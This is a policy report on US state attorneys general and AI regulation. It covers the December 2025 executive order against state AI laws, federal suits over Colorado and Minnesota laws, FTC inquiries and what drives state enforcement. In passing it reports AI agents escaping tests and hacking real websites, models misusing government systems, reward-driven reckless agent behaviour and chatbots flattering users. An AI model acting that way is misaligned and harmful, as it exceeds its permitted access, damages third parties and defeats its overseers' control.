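On 11 December 2025, after the second attempt in Congress to preempt state AI laws failed, Trump ordered his administration to act against those that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order appears in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

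| Who must act | What Trump ordered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 30 days |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 90 days |
| Commerce Department | Make states with listed laws ineligible for some federal broadband money | 90 days |
| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers | 90 days |
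| Federal Communications Commission | Begin considering a national disclosure standard that overrides state ones | 90 days after the list |
| White House advisers | Draft a law for Congress that preempts conflicting state AI laws | None |

The US attorney general created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, one day before the deadline. Its "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). It can argue that these laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations, or are otherwise unlawful.

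Trump also told every federal agency to consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants. A state that already had a conflicting AI law might have to promise not to enforce it while receiving the money. This could put a governor who wants the grant at odds with an attorney general who wants to enforce the law. In many states, voters elect the two separately, and it isn't obvious that the governor could make that promise on the attorney general's behalf.

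Weiser had already called a draft of these funding threats "unlawful and unconstitutional" in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE* and promised to go to court if Trump adopted them. Congress controls federal spending, so a state could argue that the president was adding conditions Congress had never approved. Trump's lawyers anticipated this and limited the broadband restriction to what federal law allows.

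The order bars White House advisers from proposing to preempt "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, but this restriction applies only to their draft legislation. The task force can still challenge a child safety law in court, and the Commerce Department can still put one on its list.

### What the order had produced by December 2026

Much of the plan depended on the Commerce Department's list, which was due by 11 March, because the broadband restriction and the disclosure proceeding both refer to it. In late April, Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) still described the list as something the department had been due to publish, which suggests that the department had missed the deadline.

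Colorado's 2024 law, which Trump had named in his order, required companies to manage the risk that AI would discriminate in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to invalidate it on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit later that month. Its intervention appears to have been the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal government intervenes in case seeking to invalidate Colorado AI law* (2026).

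The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because companies would have to consider race, sex and religion to avoid unequal results. It also argued that the law's exemption for AI systems that increase diversity or redress past discrimination authorized unequal treatment without the required justification, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law*. The department could not argue that a federal AI statute overrode Colorado's law, because Congress had not passed one.

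Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In May the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The attorney general enforces the new law too, but through 2029 companies get a chance to fix violations before facing penalties. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an October 2026 overview, reports that the court fight over what remained continued.

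The Justice Department was partly responsible for this retreat, but Colorado was already heading toward it. Weiser had told Congress that the law had "much room for improvement" and had urged the legislature to revise it, and the industry had campaigned against it for two years. Even after the repeal, the administration kept objecting to the law, naming it in a new proposal against state AI laws in July 2026, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

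Minnesota did better in court with its law barring websites and apps from letting users "nudify" images with AI. The law took effect on 1 August 2026 and carries penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment. The Justice Department did not say whether the judge should block the law, but argued that it went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

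On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's ban on image "nudification". He found "without hesitation" that the balance of the two sides' interests favored the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. But AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that his main reasons were that xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The ruling therefore gives little indication of whether states may regulate AI in this way. xAI appealed the same day.

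A federal court in California also refused to block a state law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. That appeal may matter more to AI safety than the other cases, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act also rely largely on disclosure. If the appeals court ruled that requiring disclosure violated a company's free speech rights, developers could use the ruling to challenge both laws.

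All three cases concern AI statutes, and none challenges an attorney general's power to use consumer protection law, public nuisance law or charity supervision against an AI company.

The order also did not stop states from passing new laws. States were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump signed it, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

Congress has not helped the president either. By early December 2026 it was considering three major proposals on the most powerful AI models: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, each would create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The 2025 moratorium,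 by contrast, would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

### One national rule or many state rules

In his order, Trump gives three reasons for a national rule. He argues that fifty different sets of state rules are expensive to follow, especially for startups, that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that states sometimes regulate conduct outside their borders.

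The argument about cost is strongest where state rules conflict. If one state required a chatbot to alert a suicidal teenager's parents and another forbade it, a developer would have to run a different version in each. California's and New York's deadlines for reporting serious incidents differ, but a developer can satisfy both by meeting the shorter one. Startups are also exempt from some of the rules, including SB 53's main duties.

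The argument about borders is stronger when applied to the attorneys general. If a judge in Florida or Arkansas restricted OpenAI's research, people elsewhere would be affected by a decision they had no vote on. Separate lawsuits, such as the eight against OpenAI, can also create a patchwork of rules without new legislation.

The attorneys general answer that Congress has set few rules and that states hear about new problems sooner because consumers often complain to them first. Their November letter lists subjects that state laws already covered, including AI-generated explicit images, deceptive messages to voters, spam calls and software that sets rents. A ban would have put enforcement of many of those laws in doubt.

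AI enforcement partly supports the claim that states act quickly. Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over its hospital software in September 2024, and several states acted on escaped AI agents within weeks. But these early actions did not necessarily solve the problem, and no state had yet won a judgment against an AI chatbot company.

Weiser offered a compromise that received little attention in the public debate. He accepted that a patchwork of state laws, including Colorado's own, imposes unnecessary costs. He would let Congress preempt state AI rules in most areas if it adopted strong federal standards and let state attorneys general enforce them. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that state attorneys general can enforce in federal court, is a precedent.

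Under Weiser's plan, companies would have one set of rules, and more than 50 officials could sue those that broke it. A president who wanted weak enforcement could not stop those officials. But if Congress wrote weak standards, states could no longer pass stronger ones. His plan therefore depends on strong standards from Congress, which had not passed a general AI safety law in either 2025 or 2026.

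### The Federal Trade Commission's two inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on unfair and deceptive practices that closely resembles the states' consumer protection laws. Its two AI inquiries are therefore the best comparison for the attorneys general's actions.

The first came on 11 September 2025, when the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots and children. By then Texas had been investigating Character.AI for nine months, and 44 attorneys general had written to the industry 17 days earlier. Reuters had also exposed Meta's chatbot rules and a senator had opened an investigation, so the timing doesn't prove that the states prompted the FTC. The FTC had also acted on the subject in January, when it referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot to the Justice Department.

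The federal inquiry was more thorough in that the FTC's questions were binding, whereas the attorneys general had not asked for any information in their letter.

The second inquiry began in the summer of 2026, after models escaped from tests and hacked real websites. The FTC confirmed around early October that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On 14 October it sent each company an investigative demand more than 50 pages long. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, and planned to make top executives testify, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*.

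States made the first public demands, starting with a letter 15 of them wrote to OpenAI in early August. The FTC may already have been investigating privately by then, so it's not certain whether the states or the FTC began first.

The FTC's request for marketing materials suggests that it was considering the same theory as the states, that companies misled the public about how safely they worked. Its inquiry was broader in that it covered Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But a win by the states could put more pressure on companies, because many states can seek thousands of dollars for each violation, while the FTC usually cannot obtain civil penalties for a company's first deceptive practice.

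The FTC sent its demands on the same day the eight states sued OpenAI. No public evidence shows that they planned this together. Cooperation would be natural, since Republicans lead the FTC and seven of those eight offices, and state and federal investigators often share documents. In May, ten Republican attorneys general had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Sam Altman's business dealings. But the states and the FTC each used their own legal powers, and neither needed the other's permission.

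The White House's position had changed by then. Trump had created a Super Intelligence Force, led in part by the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson. After learning that Anthropic's models had misused government systems, the force announced that all AI companies must report and fix such incidents immediately. When the Republican attorneys general sued OpenAI, they were pushing in the same direction as the president, although some had begun before he did. The October lawsuits are therefore weaker evidence of the states' independence than the November 2025 letter.

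The federal government kept up its campaign against state AI laws even as it became stricter with the companies. In November 2026 the Justice Department created another AI task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and to work with the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). The department had set up its first in January to sue the states.

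## Why attorneys general acted and what limits them

Most attorneys general got involved with AI through their fight with social media companies over harm to children. The danger of AI systems escaping control became a common reason to act only after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Ambition, pressure from parents and the dispute with Washington over state power also influenced what the states did, but to a lesser extent.

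### A pattern from privacy law

Attorneys general had filled a similar gap before. Citron (2016), in *The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General*, drew on records from offices around the country and interviews with attorneys general and their staff. She found that they had often acted on privacy before federal agencies did. In the 1990s, for example, while the FTC was encouraging companies to regulate themselves, attorneys general argued that consumer protection law already required basic privacy safeguards.

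Citron gives several reasons why attorneys general act quickly. They don't have to win over fellow commissioners, and they often hear about problems early. Many also want higher office, which gives them a reason to care about whatever worries voters.

States sometimes got more than federal officials had asked for. When the electronics retailer RadioShack went bankrupt and wanted to sell its customer records, the FTC argued that the buyer should follow RadioShack's privacy policy or get customers' consent. Thirty-eight attorneys general demanded more, and RadioShack agreed to destroy most of the data and cut the data points for sale on each customer from 170 to seven.

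Such agreements can affect people far beyond the states that sign them. Dishman (2021) wrote in *Settling Data Protection Law* that the FTC's settlements become "de facto regulations" because they change how companies operate nationwide. A settlement with dozens of states can do the same. Paul Nolette, a political scientist who studies attorneys general, told the Texas Tribune (2025) that they arguably hold the most powerful position in state government because they are independent and have wide discretion over what to pursue.

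The early AI cases fit this account well. *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* (Weaver, Cease and Kromm, 2026) describes attorneys general of both parties filling gaps in AI regulation while the White House took a light approach.

The lawsuits of October 2026 fit this pattern less well, because none of the eight states that sued OpenAI that month was among the 14 offices Citron listed as leaders on privacy, which included those of California, New York and Texas. One likely reason is that suing had become cheaper. The eight states drew on a shared set of chat logs and whistleblower accounts, so a small office did not have to gather all the evidence itself.

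### Children and the social media cases

The number of attorneys general who signed each letter gives a rough idea of which subjects moved them most.

| Date | Recipient | Main subject | Attorneys general |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Congress | Opposing a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws | 40 |
| August 2025 | Chatbot companies | Sexual conversations with children | 44 |
| November 2025 | Congress | Opposing another ban on state AI laws | 36 |
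| December 2025 | Chatbot companies | Flattering and delusional answers | 42 |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Agents that escaped during tests | 15 |
| September 2026 | Congress | National rules on AI safety | 26 |
| November 2026 | Congress | Protecting children online | 45 |

The two letters devoted to children have the most signatures. The most recent letter, which the National Association of Attorneys General announced on 4 November 2026, shows that concern about the escaped agents had not replaced concern about children. The August 2026 letter is harder to compare with the others because only Republicans signed it, and its organizers may not have asked Democrats to sign.

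The legal method also came from the social media cases. In *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, Zweifel-Keegan writes that the eight states' main claims follow the theory that worked against Meta. He sees the suits, seven of them by Republicans, as part of a trend of Republican attorneys general suing technology platforms, especially over children.

Those suits also include claims that are not about children. Arizona has separate claims about "unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate" medical, legal and accounting advice and about hacking incidents that OpenAI allegedly hid from consumers. Iowa emphasizes harm to older residents, which can increase the penalties. Once the states had decided to sue, they added most of their other complaints about AI.

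Parents and campaign groups supplied much of the evidence, including the tests of Character.AI behind the December 2025 letter. Families also sued before the attorneys general acted. Texas began investigating Character.AI days after two families sued it, and Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware wrote to OpenAI ten days after Adam Raine's parents sued the company.

Campaigners had much less success when they asked for something an attorney general did not already want or could not easily win. Public Citizen had urged that OpenAI's nonprofit be dissolved, but neither California nor Delaware tried to do so. The campaign for nonprofit control, by contrast, asked for something both offices may already have favored. Outside pressure therefore seems to have influenced which cases the officials took up, and when, more than what they were willing to do.

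### Concern about AI itself

Neither of the 2025 letters to chatbot companies mentioned loss of control. The agreements with OpenAI that October did concern the safety of powerful models, but the mission of OpenAI's nonprofit had already brought that subject to the attention of Bonta and Jennings. A joint letter has to suit dozens of signatories, so some attorneys general may have worried about catastrophic risk earlier and said so elsewhere.

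Kwame Raoul, the attorney general of Illinois, is the clearest example of the change after July 2026. In August 2025 he helped lead the letter on children, which wished the companies success in the AI race. Thirteen months later he and 25 others told Congress that unchecked AI development could threaten the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026).

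In the September letter, the attorneys general also explained why an agent might break into someone else's computers. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching its goal, which can lead it to take reckless measures to finish a task. They wrote that the industry had known about this behavior for years. In December 2025 they had blamed another form of reinforcement learning for flattery, so they now attributed both harm to users and loss of control to the way companies reward their models.

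Brenna Bird of Iowa changed in a similar way. She signed the December 2025 letter on flattery and led the August 2026 letter on escaped agents.

The timing suggests that the hacking alarmed these officials. It also made AI safety less politically risky to take up, because they could point to a real attack instead of a prediction. The two explanations are hard to separate, but Bonta's lawsuit supports the first. It does not depend on an injured child or a grieving family, and a case about the security of test environments is hard to explain to voters. Cheng reports that Bonta, before suing, described the response his office needed as "all hands on deck".

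### Elections and ambition

Attorneys general have a reputation for wanting to become governor. In Texas, all six of Ken Paxton's predecessors went on to run for governor or the US Senate. If ambition explained the pressure on AI companies, attorneys general running for higher office should have been more active than the rest.

State AG Report's *2026 State AG Elections* (2026) lists six attorneys general who were running for other offices in August 2026. Phil Weiser of Colorado, Aaron Ford of Nevada, Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma and Alan Wilson of South Carolina were running for governor, Paxton for the Senate, and Marty Jackley of South Dakota for the House. The list may leave out candidates who had already lost a primary.

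Five of the six candidates for higher office, all but Paxton, had signed the August 2025 letter on children. That is nearly the same proportion as among all states, 42 of which signed. Only Wilson was among the eight officials who led the two 2025 letters to chatbot companies, and none of the six sued OpenAI in October 2026. By these measures, the candidates were no more active than their colleagues.

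Their work on AI doesn't seem to have decided their own elections either. Wilson won, according to the Associated Press's *Republican Alan Wilson wins election for governor in South Carolina* (2026), and Paxton, one of the first to act against AI companies, lost.

Re-election is harder to dismiss as a motive. The eight states sued OpenAI less than three weeks before the November election, and six of them were electing an attorney general. But 31 attorney general offices were on the ballot nationwide, so a random group of eight states would have included about five with such an election. Bird, one of those who sued, lost 51% to 49%, according to WilmerHale's *2026 State Attorney General Elections* (2026), a law firm's guide to the results. Bonta was also running for another term, according to Foley & Lardner's *State Attorneys General Elections in 2026* (2026), but he sued OpenAI 13 days after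 the vote.

Ambitious attorneys general may still have real concerns. In Citron's account, they respond to the public partly because they want votes. A more serious danger is that an official will make requests that attract attention rather than ones a court can grant. Florida's request to stop ChatGPT from using the word "I" may be an example.

### Defending state power

The dispute over preemption explains the letters to Congress better than it explains the investigations. Texas was already acting against AI companies in 2024, before Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws. Most of the states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 had not signed the November 2025 letter opposing such a federal ban.

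The attorneys general were also open to federal regulation. In September 2026, Raoul and the other signatories asked Congress to regulate AI quickly, as long as states could still oversee the industry. An office that wanted only to protect its own authority would have had little reason to ask for a powerful federal regulator.

### The task force with OpenAI and Microsoft

Some attorneys general also tried working with the companies. On 13 November 2025, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Derek Brown of Utah, a Republican, announced an AI task force in partnership with OpenAI, Microsoft and other developers. According to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorneys General Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task Force* (2025), the group would identify new problems, develop basic safeguards for developers to follow, and give attorneys general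 a permanent forum to coordinate their responses. The Attorney General Alliance helps run the task force. Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025) describes the alliance as a bipartisan nonprofit where attorneys general discuss policy and enforcement.

More than a year later, there was no public sign of the promised safeguards. Over two years, a different task force created by Washington state's legislature produced eleven policy recommendations and the three reports that the law required, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. Jackson and Brown set no public deadline for their group.

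The task force could give attorneys general information they need from developers, such as how reliably software can estimate a user's age or how often a suicide warning is a false alarm. Without it, they may write safeguards that companies cannot follow. An agreed standard could also help a state in court, because a company that helped write a safeguard and then ignored it would struggle to call it unreasonable.

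The case against the partnership is that OpenAI and Microsoft were helping to write rules for themselves, and could advertise it whether or not any rules followed. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, praised the attorneys general for their "key role" in earning people's trust in the technology. Less than four weeks later, Jackson did not sign the December letter to chatbot companies, although he had helped lead the one in August. Neither North Carolina nor Utah sued OpenAI in 2026.

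This is weak evidence of industry influence. Tennessee, another leader of the August letter, also stayed out in December, although it had no such partnership. Much of the industry wanted a ban on state AI laws, but Jackson and Brown helped lead the letter against it twelve days after announcing the task force. Utah was also still suing Snap over a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. If the task force has produced no safeguards, the companies have probably gained little from it beyond some good publicity.

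### Lobbying and political money

Companies have long tried to influence attorneys general. In 2014 *The New York Times* reported that lobbyists were using campaign donations and corporate-sponsored conferences to persuade attorneys general to drop investigations or accept favorable settlements. The Attorney General Alliance has taken money from corporate sponsors.

AI companies and their backers now also have large political funds. Leading the Future, whose supporters include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Meta set up funds for state politics. The best-known target of this spending was Alex Bores, a legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and then ran for Congress. An attorney general who is running for governor or senator could face similar opposition.

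Lobbying can also be less public. WilmerHale advises companies to use the weeks before new attorneys general take office to review pending investigations and settlement talks and prepare to approach the incoming staff. Swain Wood, who co-chairs the firm's practice in this field, used to work for North Carolina's attorney general, according to NPR's *New wave of Democratic attorneys general may reshape the justice system* (2026). Former officials know how an office makes decisions and whom to call, which can help a company comply with the law or persuade the office to ask for less.

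Outsiders can rarely tell whether such efforts work, because an attorney general who decides not to sue usually doesn't have to explain why. Citron criticized the offices for being reluctant to issue closing letters, in which they tell a company that its practices comply with the law. If attorneys general published these letters, other companies would learn what is acceptable and the public could see why a case ended.

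### Few technical staff

Attorneys general employ many more lawyers than security engineers. A lawyer can show that a company broke a promise, but judging whether a test environment could have contained a model takes a security engineer. The Texas office, one of the largest in the country, has more than 4,000 employees, including 750 lawyers. Its staff also enforce child support orders, investigate Medicaid fraud and defend state agencies in court, so only a fraction of them can work on technology. Paxton hired expensive outside lawyers for his major cases against technology companies.

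An attorney general's office can also lose expertise quickly. Nearly two-thirds of the lawyers in Texas's Medicaid fraud unit left after the office's leadership forced out the unit's chief, the Texas Tribune reports. A team of three or four AI specialists would be even more vulnerable to departures, particularly if AI companies offered them several times their state salaries.

Several offices have been trying to catch up. DLA Piper's *The State AG Dispatch* (2026) says that attorneys general have invested in internal capacity as federal priorities have shifted. California announced an AI oversight program in February 2026. New York, which Platformer reports is leading the 42-state investigation of OpenAI, announced an AI safety and enforcement unit on 17 November.

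The New York unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act from 1 January 2027 and supply technical expertise to investigations across the office, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit's head, Cristy Phillips, was special counsel in the Economic Justice Division, where the unit will be based. It will also handle privacy, cybersecurity, scams and online safety. These subjects draw a steady flow of public complaints, which could easily crowd out the slower work of checking whether a developer's safety tests are any good.

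A special unit doesn't by itself give a state access to a company's information. California had its program and regular meetings with OpenAI, but Bonta still had to rely on the company to tell him how many times it had lost control of its agents. Outside researchers could help if the state hired them and decided what they examined. OpenAI set the limits on METR and Redwood Research's study of the July attack.

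### Acting late and settling

Attorneys general usually act after something has gone wrong. The families mentioned in the December 2025 letter had already lost someone, and Bonta sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face. This delay is tolerable when a company can refund its customers or fix its product, but it would be much less so if an escaped agent shut down a hospital's computers.

Attorneys general have sometimes acted without waiting for harm. Texas could act against Pieces, the hospital software company, without an injured patient because it had a measurable claim to check. Bonta and Jennings negotiated with OpenAI before it restructured, but they did so as supervisors of a charity. Broader preventive work has come from elsewhere in state government. In September 2026, for example, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California officials to speed up a new system for independent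 audits of AI models.

Most cases end in an agreement rather than a ruling. Citron thought that attorneys general relied too much on weak informal agreements, and some of their agreements on AI are also weak. Pieces paid no penalty, and California's memorandum with OpenAI sets no penalty for a breach. Meta accepted much stronger terms only once a trial was under way. A company has less reason to accept an outside auditor if it doubts that the state can take it to trial.

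Settlements also leave the law unclear. If OpenAI settled with all eight states now, no court would have decided whether a chatbot is a product or whether its answers are protected speech, and the next company sued would raise the same defenses.

### New officials and state borders

Eleven new attorneys general will take office in January 2027. Democrats won five offices that Republicans had held, in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Democrats will therefore take over two of the eight lawsuits against OpenAI, Iowa's and Kansas's, as well as Texas's investigations of Character.AI and Meta.

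The states are the plaintiffs, so the lawsuits will continue unless a new attorney general drops or settles them. The newcomers may not do either, since many are skeptical of AI, according to WilmerHale. Nate Willems, who beat Bird in Iowa, campaigned on consumer protection and corporate accountability. Wood told NPR that he expected more bipartisan coalitions, particularly on economic issues. But a company that can delay a case past an election may still get an easier opponent, because a new attorney general has less reason to defend a predecessor's most ambitious requests, such as limits on self-improving models. NPR notes that the newcomers will also face pressure from local businesses.

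Jurisdiction is a more lasting limit. A state court can give orders to OpenAI because the company does business in the state, but it has little practical power over a foreign developer that has no American office or assets and lets anyone download its models. Even within the United States, the safeguards in California's memorandum bind only OpenAI.

In their September letter, the attorneys general asked Congress for federal oversight of safety testing led by experts and a government-led response to incidents with published findings, neither of which their own offices could provide. They also wanted experienced people to make critical safety decisions without having to maximize profit. Bonta and Jennings had obtained a version of that rule from one company, and Congress could apply it to all companies.
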